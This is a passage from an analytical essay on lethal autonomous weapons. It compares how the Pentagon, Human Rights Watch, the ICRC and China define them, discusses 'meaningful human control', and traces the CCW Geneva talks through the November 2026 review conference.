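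Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), published two days before the Pentagon issued the first directive, sorted robotic weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, the robot attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. The organisation called a weapon "fully autonomous" if the human was out of the loop, or was on the loop but supervised too little to make a difference.

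That wording resembles the Pentagon's, but it covers far fewer weapons. The Pentagon's definition included weapons that navies had used for decades, whereas Human Rights Watch (2012) described fully autonomous weapons as "future weapons" when it announced the report, and Human Rights Watch (2014) still held that they "do not yet exist".

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. It explained in its 2021 position that a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This definition covers air defences and some loitering munitions already in service, and the ICRC has said that mines can count as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

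China's position paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018 went to the other extreme. It listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, settings and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

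Few commanders would want such a weapon. The fourth feature alone would make it unlawful, since humanitarian law already forbids weapons that forces cannot direct at a military target.

### Hard cases

The Phalanx gun on a warship can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself once the crew puts it in automatic mode. Under the Pentagon's definition, it is an autonomous weapon that commanders may use without special approval. Human Rights Watch treated such defences as forerunners of the weapons it wanted to ban.

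Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is harder for campaigners to classify. It circles over an area, searches for radar transmitters and dives into one. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) write in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that it can attack radars whose exact positions were unknown before launch and return to base if it finds none. The Harpy selects the particular radar to attack after the crew has set the area and the kind of target. It therefore seems to meet Human Rights Watch's description of a fully autonomous weapon, although the organisation wrote some twenty years after the Harpy entered service that no such weapon existed.

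A landmine "selects" its victim only in the sense that someone steps on it. If that counts as selecting a target, autonomous weapons are centuries old and have little to do with AI. An old-fashioned mine also nearly meets China's definition of an autonomous weapon. It kills, acts without human involvement, often cannot be switched off remotely and does not distinguish soldiers from children, but it does not learn, which the definition also requires.

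Both the facts and the definition are in dispute for the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that Libyan government forces had used weapons such as the Kargu-2 against convoys and retreating fighters, and that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that the manufacturer, STM, disputed this and says that a human operator performs precision strikes. The missing data link does not settle the matter, because a homing missile also flies without one and is semi-autonomous if a person picked the target first. The answer depends on who or what chose the targets in Libya, which the public evidence does not establish.

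The V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, may be a clearer case. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

Some software recommends targets and leaves a person to approve each one. The directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to point out possible targets to its operator, and such software is not an autonomous weapon under any of the four definitions.

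| Case | Department of Defense, 2012 | Human Rights Watch, 2012 ("fully autonomous") | ICRC | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Yes, supervised | Forerunner, unless supervision is nominal | Yes | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes by the wording, though it said none existed | Yes | No |
| Landmine | Excluded by name | No, not a robot | Yes, rudimentary | No, because it does not learn |
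| Kargu-2 in Libya | Yes, if it chose its targets | Yes, if it chose its targets | Yes, if it chose its targets | No |
| Software that recommends targets | No, at most semi-autonomous | No, human in the loop | No | No |

Michael Horowitz argued in *Why Words Matter*, a 2016 law journal article, that a broad definition of autonomous weapons would extend a ban to guided weapons and defences that many armed forces already rely on, and those forces would refuse it. States could easily accept a ban with a definition narrow enough to exclude everything in service, but it might not restrain anything they plan to build. Choosing a definition therefore settles most of the policy argument, even though the discussion looks technical. In another article that year, he added that autonomy can be in a munition, in the vehicle that carries munitions, or in a system that plans a whole operation. People who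 have different levels in mind will disagree about the danger without noticing why.

China's behaviour fits the argument. In the same month as its position paper, it told the Geneva meeting that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Under China's own definition of these weapons, the ban would have required it to give up almost nothing.

But Horowitz's dilemma is sharpest if the only option is to ban everything the definition covers. The Pentagon combined a broad definition with an approval procedure. The ICRC's definition is even broader, but since 2021 it has asked states to ban only weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest. With different rules for different weapons, states can accept a broad definition without giving up their missile defences. They would then argue over which weapons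 fall under which rule.

### Meaningful human control

Some campaigners preferred to start with the human's role. In April 2013 Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, published a paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons. Ministers had given assurances that weapons would remain under human control. Article 36 asked what that control consisted of and proposed that states require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Without the word "individual", one decision could cover a month of fighting by machines. The phrase spread quickly. Researchers used it in their 2015 open letter, and the ICRC still urged states to preserve such control in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

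The word "meaningful" excludes control that exists only on paper. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained in a 2016 briefing for the Geneva talks that a person who presses a button whenever a computer says so, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They proposed four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
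- The user has accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the setting.
- A person acts in time and can also intervene in time.
- Someone is accountable for the result.

Horowitz and Scharre had offered a shorter list in a 2015 primer for CNAS. They wrote that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Operators should also know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers should test the weapon and commanders should train its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

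The main difference is over human control after launch. Roff and Moyes wanted people to be able to intervene at that stage, while Horowitz and Scharre put more weight on the decision to fire and the preparation for it. Horowitz and Scharre argued that any standard should start from how people use existing weapons. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, for example, and a standard that most weapons of the past century would fail would demand more control than soldiers had ever had.

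This standard gives different results for different hard cases. A crew that switches on its missile defence under attack, understands what the system shoots at and can switch it off may have meaningful control, even if it has only seconds to intervene. A Harpy launched for a short flight over an area where the only radars are military could satisfy Horowitz and Scharre, but probably not if it were sent over a city on old intelligence. A mine that remains in the ground for decades fails the standard on almost any reading.

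Software that recommends targets falls outside every definition in the table, but it can still fail this test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned that the meaning of "human-in-the-loop" was shifting from hands-on remote control to pressing "go" with little insight into the machine's choice. Unlike a definition of autonomous weapons, a standard of human control covers this danger. But control depends on how an army uses a weapon on a given day, so it is much harder for another state to check than the number of missiles in silos.

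The most common objection to "meaningful human control" is that states agreed on the phrase because it committed them to so little. Rebecca Crootof wrote in 2016 that it had gained broad support without any consensus on what it required. One government could read it as requiring a person to approve every shot and another as requiring a commander to decide to send a swarm into an area, and both could claim to comply.

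The United States preferred its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but this is no more precise. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats defended the phrase's flexibility because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. Crootof also saw some value in vagueness, because it lets states agree now and work out the content as the technology develops, but she wanted existing humanitarian law to set a minimum.

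Humanitarian law already contains vague standards. Its rule against excessive civilian harm sets no numerical limit, and soldiers and courts have had to work out what it means case by case. This precedent is a fair defence of a vague standard as law, but a weaker one for arms control, where a state gives something up because it expects its rivals to do the same and needs to know what they have promised.

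### Sorting weapons by target

Aguirre thought the phrase "autonomous weapons" lumped together machines that pose very different dangers. He set aside cyber weapons and AI that only helps people make decisions, and sorted the rest by what they attack.

He worried most about weapons that kill people. He worried less about those that attack crewed vehicles or military installations, because a tank is far more likely than a person to be a lawful target, and any large-scale destruction these weapons cause falls on the enemy's forces. He expected armies to replace crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones if such weapons worked well. Machines would then attack other machines, as already happens in missile defence. He knew of nobody who wanted to ban automatic defences on ships, though he noted that a very effective shield against ballistic missiles could upset nuclear deterrence.

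This sorting led him to propose prohibiting small drones that hunt people and leaving most defences unrestricted. The sorting separates the hard cases more clearly than degrees of autonomy do. Phalanx and the Harpy attack objects, while an anti-personnel mine attacks people, as would a Kargu-2 if it hunted retreating soldiers. The Pentagon had made a similar distinction in 2012, when its permission for supervised defences excluded human targets.

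The ICRC has taken the idea furthest in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which proposed banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire the weapons.

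The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry passengers by the afternoon, and a weapon working from a stored profile would not detect the change. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text contained this limit, but the July 2026 draft contained neither the limit nor a ban on targeting people.

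A rule based on targets also has gaps. A weapon that destroys a truck also kills the driver, so the rule reduces the risk to civilians more than it reduces killing by machines. The target may also depend on software, so a drone that recognises tanks could be reprogrammed to recognise people without a new airframe. Scharre and Lamberth suggested a cruder rule for this case, prohibiting all small armed drones, with or without AI. Rivals could see whether a drone was small and armed, but armies would also have to give up small armed drones that people pilot remotely.

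### Why "no AI" cannot work like "no gas"

A focal point is a line so simple that states can coordinate on it without detailed rules. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed the idea, used poison gas as an example. A rule allowing "some gas" would lead to arguments about how much, where and against whom, while each side could expect the other to understand "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth count such clarity as one of several conditions for successful arms control.

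"No AI" is as short a rule as "no gas", but it is less clear, and violations would be harder to see. Experts do not agree on what counts as AI, so two governments could accept the rule and mean different things by it. Soldiers usually notice gas, but a "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one. Much military AI is also used outside weapons. Software that predicts engine failures, for example, hurts nobody directly but puts more aircraft in the air. Banning such software would make the rule absurdly broad, but exempting it would require a list of permitted uses, which a focal point is supposed to make unnecessary.

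"No autonomous weapons" lies somewhere between the two. It names a class of weapons and sounds absolute, but it depends on a contested definition. Scharre and Lamberth show that a ban can work despite this. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions prohibit the use of these weapons "under any circumstances" and put the complicated exceptions in the definitions. The cluster munitions treaty, for instance, exempts certain weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target, so a modest form of autonomy is one reason a weapon is permitted.

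Scharre and Lamberth concluded that an early ban on a new weapon is more likely to last if it describes what the weapon is meant to do, as the ban on blinding lasers does, than if it relies on technical details that may change. The 1899 ban on poison gas, for example, covered only projectiles that spread it, so it did not apply when Germany first released gas from canisters in World War I.

### The definition in the Geneva text of 2026

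In October 2025, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) still listed how to define these weapons and how to ensure human control among the main disagreements in Geneva. The experts' group settled on a text in September 2026, and nearly 130 countries agreed to it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The chair's June draft already contained the core of the definition. As Sari (2026) quotes it, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its human operator stepping in. This is close to the Pentagon's 2012 wording, with "identify" added. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported in January that the chair had restored "identify" and removed a passage defining "lethal". Some delegations feared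 that "identify" would narrow the definition, and the chair added a subparagraph to address this. For example, requiring identification could exclude a landmine whose pressure fuse only reacts to weight.

Before the group adopted the report, the chair put on record the group's understanding of the definition in paragraph 25. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he called the definition a "working characterization" and said that it depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function.

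The chair's reading departs from Scharre and Lamberth's advice to focus on a weapon's intended purpose, because any manufacturer can say that it intends a person to make the decision, as STM does with the Kargu-2. It also differs from the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which depends on what they are "intended" to engage. Anduril's Altius drones, described in Just Security, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. They can pass as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's standard, but their capability should bring them within the chair's definition, whatever the operator's instructions are.

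An automatic missile defence would also seem to qualify, but software that only recommends targets would not. The text also makes an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group identified by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class, such as tanks, and the machine decides which tanks to attack, the exception does not apply.

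Just Security had raised a difficult example under the similar American rule. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, they have to judge which ones belonged to the formation. The chair's explanation leaves unclear whether people or machines selected the targets in that case. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update its directive within 90 days, so the American definition may also change.

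The definition creates no legal obligation, and the treaty conference that followed in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Agreement on the text also did not end the dispute over human control. The ICRC valued the paragraph on "human judgement and control" for its practical detail and wanted it and the definition to serve as a basis for binding rules. Turkey accepted the report but stated for the record that the report's references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

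## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the lessons drawn from them

When the expert group settled on its definition in September 2026, governments had discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than twelve years without starting to negotiate a treaty. Long before then, scholars had offered explanations that lead to different advice. If the consensus rule is to blame, supporters of a treaty should leave the CCW, but leaving will gain much less if the leading military powers simply want the weapons.

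### From informal talks to the guiding principles

The subject reached the United Nations through its human rights bodies. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to suspend work on "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on rules. In November the parties to the CCW decided to hold four days of informal talks on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Diplomats kept this clumsy phrase for the next decade, partly because they could use it without accepting that such weapons exist.

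The informal meetings took place in the spring of 2014, 2015 and 2016. In October 2016, Sauer wrote for the Arms Control Association that the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly's disarmament committee had also taken up the topic, but the CCW had become the main venue. In December 2016 the CCW's review conference, which meets about every five years, set up the Group of Governmental Experts, as the CCW's *Final report* (2017) records. Any party may attend the group, and many of those who attend as experts are diplomats. The group could discuss options but had no authority to negotiate. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because several states had not paid their dues, and it met only in November.

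By then 22 countries wanted a ban. Bode and Huelss (2018) pointed out in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that none of them was a major developer of autonomous weapons.

The group's best-known product is a list of guiding principles. It agreed on ten in 2018 and added one on the interaction between people and machines in 2019, and the parties endorsed all eleven that November. In short form they are:

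1. Humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
2. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to machines.
3. Human-machine interaction, which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use complies with the law.
4. States must ensure accountability, including by keeping these weapons within a responsible chain of human command.
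5. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
6. States that develop or buy such weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire them.
7. Risk assessment should form part of design, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider how the technology could help forces comply with the law.
9. Policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human.
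10. Measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
11. The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, since it seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

Most of these principles restate existing law or list matters for governments to consider. The principle on human-machine interaction comes closest to a new standard, but it lets a state place human involvement at almost any stage, including programming. No government had to change a weapon or a procedure because of the list. States that were content with slow talks could also cite the final principle, as agreed text, against moving the subject to another forum.

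### What the governments wanted

The United States held that existing law was sufficient and that autonomy could help soldiers obey it. A 2018 US working paper gave examples such as munitions that home in on a target more accurately than a person can aim, or that disable themselves if they miss. On this view, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States proposed non-binding guidance instead. In 2022 it submitted a paper on "principles and good practices" with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and in 2023 it began promoting a voluntary declaration on military AI outside the CCW.

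Russia also relied on existing law, but it resisted the discussion more than the United States did. In 2017 it called the absence of working examples the main problem with the talks. In a 2024 paper that Jurist summarises, it argued that the group had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and to do so by consensus. By February 2025, when it fielded the V2U, Russia could no longer plausibly object that there were too few examples.

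China's position sounded much closer to the campaigners'. In 2016 it said it would support a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, "to fill the legal gap". Bode and Huelss observed that China had not said which weapons it meant. In 2018 China defined them so narrowly that a ban would have placed few limits on China. In 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate, but it described the unacceptable ones in much the same terms as in 2018.

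The states that wanted a ban were mostly small or middle-sized, and many were in Latin America. Pakistan was one of the first to seek one. In 2022 ten of these states submitted a roadmap towards a new protocol, and eleven submitted a full draft of a "Protocol VI".

In November 2017 France and Germany proposed a middle course, a political declaration that people should continue to make the ultimate decisions about lethal force, followed by a code of conduct and a committee of technical experts. A declaration would have recorded what most states already accepted without making them wait for a treaty, but campaigners feared that governments would adopt one and stop there. By 2022 the two countries, with Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, had turned to a "two-tier" approach. States would outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate other autonomous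 weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists another joint paper, from France, Germany and five other European states. The two-tier idea was more successful than the declaration, and by 2026 it had become the usual way to describe a possible treaty.

### The mandate that states did not get in 2021

Treaty supporters hoped that the review conference of December 2021 would authorise negotiations, but the United States, Russia and India were among those that refused. The conference instead gave the expert group ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and allowed it to take into account "the example of existing protocols" and "other options". Both sides could accept this mandate because supporters could treat the mention of protocols as an opening, while opponents had agreed only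 to look at an example.

The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2022) gives the outcome of that year's talks. The group met for five days in March, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia would not accept the agenda, so most of that session was informal, and the group did not adopt an agenda until 25 July. It then discussed the substance for parts of two days and spent the rest of the week on the wording of its report.

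Delegations had put forward five options: a binding instrument, a non-binding one, clarification of how existing law applies, a combination of prohibitions and regulations based on humanitarian law, and no new legal measures. The group recorded all five without choosing among them. It concluded that states are responsible for their unlawful acts, including those involving autonomous weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must obey humanitarian law. Nobody had disputed either point. The group recommended continuing under nearly the same mandate, except that it should now "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

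### An instrument of undecided force, 2023–2026

The talks became more concrete in 2023. That May the group agreed that forces must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also listed some ways to keep other autonomous weapons within the law, such as limiting their targets, where they operate and for how long. In November the parties gave the group the new task of drafting "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (CCW, 2025).

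Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In December 2023 the Assembly voted by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the secretary-general to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. Russia and India voted against, China abstained, and the United States voted in favour. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 to 3 and led to two days of consultations in New York the following May. In 2025 the United States voted against a further resolution, as did Russia. The resolutions created no rules and opened no treaty negotiations, but the votes showed that few states were willing to oppose them openly.

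Progress in Geneva remained uneven. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and did little beyond setting dates for 2026. In January, the expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, urged delegations not to bring new ideas to a text that had to be ready for the review conference in November, Reaching Critical Will also reported. In March, he told Reuters that states which waited would be "overtaken by technological developments", in a report carried by bdnews24 (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to an automatic UN transcript.

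In October there were two proposed timetables for a treaty. A group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a further General Assembly resolution on 29 October. Løvold works for Lex International Fund, which wants a treaty, and his reports from Geneva are detailed but openly partisan.

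The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan. Jurist's description shows that the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, made halfway through the week, included states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened next. By Thursday evening delegates had put brackets, which mark disagreement, around every operative part of the proposal. Some wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Overnight, the majority gave up the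 protocol for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" and then without it. At about two in the morning the text on the screen still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three both phrases were gone. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.

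According to Jurist's summary, the draft final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This is a small change from the earlier mandates.

| Decision | What the parties authorised |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Informal meetings to discuss the subject |
| December 2016 | An expert group to explore options and recommend some of them |
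| December 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| November 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that states had agreed to launch the elaboration of an instrument and that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". His government called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both assessments are fair, because the parties have accepted that there should be a single instrument but have not settled whether it will impose any obligations. The word "elaborate" was already in use in 2021, but it did not then refer to a single instrument.

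### The consensus rule

Campaigners usually blame the consensus rule first. Løvold called the conference a "masterclass" in how the rule turns wide support into a weak text, and the sequence of drafts supports his view. The majority made each concession that night because the conference could not adopt a text that Russia rejected. The rule also gives a reluctant state leverage well before the final decision. Russia delayed the work over the agenda in March 2022 and November 2026.

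But under the same rule, the parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 and adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003. A veto stops a treaty only if a government wants to use it, so the rule alone cannot explain why the talks on autonomous weapons failed when the earlier ones succeeded.

The consensus rule explains why the CCW has produced no treaty on autonomous weapons, but not why states have not negotiated one elsewhere. In December 2016 the General Assembly opened negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons although five nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, voted against, and the treaty was ready the following July. It received 122 votes, fewer than the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2023 and 2024. The states that supported those resolutions could have used the Assembly in the same way, but asked for reports and consultations instead. Some of them evidently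 did not want a treaty badly enough to negotiate one without the major powers, or doubted that such a treaty would be worth having.

### The interests of leading military powers

A simpler explanation is that the states able to build the weapons want to keep them. This fits the broad pattern throughout. No major developer was among the 22 countries that wanted a ban in 2017. The Straits Times reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that the main opponents of binding rules were large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

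China, France and Germany all make advanced weapons and have all proposed to prohibit some autonomous ones, but they are less exceptional than their speeches suggest because their proposals would require them to give up little. China's definition leaves almost nothing to ban. France and Germany would outlaw only weapons that operate wholly outside human control and a chain of command, which no competent army would want to field.

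States' interests do not easily explain the timing of their positions. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against the next one, after a change of administration, although its military had valued autonomous weapons throughout. Russia opposed new rules in 2017, when it said no working examples existed, so it must have been defending weapons it expected to have. "Interests" therefore means what a particular government believes about a weapon's future value, and such beliefs can change. The United States at first opposed the ban on blinding lasers and then became one of its leading supporters. Britain, France and Germany gave up landmines they had in stock.

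The theory also risks circularity. If a state that accepts a limit must have had little interest in the weapon, no outcome could count against the theory. A fair test needs evidence of military value that is independent of how a state votes. For autonomous weapons, that evidence became much stronger after 2022. The Straits Times reports that forces have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. States' interest in the weapons therefore explains the deadlock in 2026 better than it explains the slow start in 2014, when few governments knew how useful the weapons would be.

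### A campaign modelled on lasers and landmines

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer partly blamed the campaigners. In a 2021 article they compared how the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the successful efforts against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines described the problem, whom they tried to persuade and which forum they chose.

Opponents of blinding lasers and landmines could explain what each weapon was and what it did to people. Blinding lasers caused a familiar injury. Sweden and Switzerland took up the issue in 1986. The ICRC joined in 1989 and held four expert meetings on the medical, technical and legal questions instead of shaming governments. It argued that the weapon caused unnecessary suffering, that people fear blindness more than almost any other wound, and that blinded veterans would need lifelong care. The United States dropped its opposition but secured a narrow text,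 which covers lasers designed to blind permanently and excludes accidental injuries from other lasers. Opponents of landmines could point to a visible object and tens of thousands of maimed civilians.

Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that many different weapons can have. A person hit by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as a person hit by a piloted one, so there is no distinctive injury to photograph. It is also unclear whether such weapons are unlawful in themselves. Rosert and Sauer found that the campaign had nevertheless kept to the old pattern: it argued that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, asked for a ban and worked within the CCW with the option of leaving. *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary from IFSH, Rosert's research institute in Hamburg, gives the main conclusion that autonomous weapons, unlike other weapons, cannot be banned as a category.

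They recommended that campaigners change their approach by basing their case on human dignity, asking for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a prohibition, and pressing for majority voting within the CCW. The first recommendation rests on an argument that Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* develops at more length. If autonomous weapons are wrong only because they cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, they become acceptable once engineers solve that problem. The dignity objection would still apply, because it holds that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill a person, and that letting it decide treats the victim as an object, even when the victim is a lawful target.

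Defenders of the weapons can answer that an artillery shell doesn't understand death either, and that gunners often know nothing about the people they hit. Proponents of the argument also have to explain why death from an accurate machine is a greater wrong than death from a frightened soldier's mistake. The argument applies only to weapons that kill people, so it gives no reason to limit machines that fight other machines, which were the ones that worried Aguirre and others concerned about escalation.

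Later events provide a partial test, since the campaign did change. Stop Killer Robots now seeks new international law to ensure human control over force, and it campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", which is close to the argument from dignity. Support also grew, from 22 states in 2017 to 98 in 2026, but the figures measure different things. The 22 states wanted a ban, while the 98 supported, or were open to, some binding instrument, a milder demand that naturally attracts more states. Even so, the new approach did not persuade the United States or Russia.

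The comparison also rests on few cases. Blinding lasers and landmines are two successes, but they differ from autonomous weapons in military value as well as in how campaigners presented them. Armies had little use for a laser that only blinds. Rosert and Sauer show convincingly that the arguments from earlier campaigns fitted autonomous weapons badly, but it is much less certain that better arguments would have produced a treaty. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer thought a binding duty to retain meaningful human control was hard to achieve in the CCW but feasible. He belongs to an organisation that co-founded the campaign, so he criticised it as a supporter.

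### Disagreement over terms

Many observers thought the talks were stuck because governments could not agree on what "autonomous" meant. In 2018 Bode and Huelss wrote that different views of autonomy hampered the discussions. Some states had no working definition. Britain reserved the word for a system able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which excluded anything likely to be built soon, while the American definition covered weapons already in service.

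Agreement on a common definition did not clear the way for negotiations, which suggests that the lack of one was not the main obstacle. The group provisionally agreed on a definition in 2025, although the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The group adopted the definition in its report the following September. Ten weeks later the review conference still refused to authorise negotiations. The dispute was over the words "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Løvold's account of the final night does not mention the meaning of "autonomous weapon".

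This is about as clear a test as diplomacy provides, and the result counts heavily against the explanation. The agreement was arguably thin, since the chair called the definition a working characterisation and states continued to differ over human control. But governments often negotiate a treaty's definitions together with its rules, as they did for cluster munitions, so a state that insists on settling every term first may have other reasons for waiting.

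Britain's definition, like China's, would have let it accept a ban while giving up almost nothing, so the disagreement over definitions arose partly from the conflict over what each side would have to give up.

### Practice before law

Bode and Huelss argued that international norms arise partly from practice, as armed forces design, test and use weapons and train soldiers to operate them. They thought that diplomats and most scholars were neglecting this practice. Researchers on norms usually study public debate, in which governments and campaigners argue about what is right and then write it into law.

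Their argument depends on distinguishing fundamental norms, such as respect for human rights, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works efficiently within an organisation. An engineer or officer who decides how long an operator has to veto an attack is making a procedural decision. If enough militaries make the same decision, that amount of involvement comes to count as proper human control, and the procedural norm determines what the fundamental norm means in practice. Militaries may therefore have settled what human control means before diplomats agree to require it.

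Very different levels of human supervision could pass as human control. Bode and Huelss cite the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who distinguished five levels, ranging from a person deliberating about each target before starting an attack to a program selecting the target and giving a person limited time to object.

Bode and Huelss's 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, treats air defence as the best example of military practice setting norms. Forces have used air defence systems with autonomous features for decades, and in doing so have set standards for what counts as meaningful human control, without any public decision that those standards were enough. Newer weapons followed the same pattern, and were tested or used before the expert group first met. The United States tested a swarm of 103 small drones that made collective decisions, and according to media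 reports Azerbaijan used the Israeli Harop, a loitering munition that can find and attack targets by itself, against a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016.

In a shorter piece for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bode and Huelss (2017) mentioned submarine warfare as a precedent. Before World War I, states had agreed that a warship should not sink a merchant vessel without first securing the safety of its crew. Submarines could rarely do this safely, and unrestricted attacks weakened the rule. Governments were still able to reassert it for submarines in the 1930s, although both sides broke it again in World War II.

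The text of 2026 supports Bode and Huelss's theory in one respect: military practice has shaped what counts as a reasonable rule. The text's definition closely follows the wording that the Pentagon had used since 2012 to manage its own weapons programmes, and hardly any government proposes to ban the automatic defences that navies already have. The theory explains the deadlock less well. Armies had laid mines for generations, with manuals and training for their use, yet more than 120 states signed a ban in 1997. Established practice makes a rule harder to obtain, but it doesn't decide the outcome. Bode and Huelss also don't say how much practice it takes to create a norm, so it is hard to name an observation that would prove them wrong.

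On their account, militaries make norms while diplomats negotiate, so a slow negotiation does more than postpone the result. Each year without rules favours the states that are fielding weapons. The two further years agreed in November 2026 would therefore benefit Russia and the United States, whatever the expert group eventually recommends.

### Leaving the CCW

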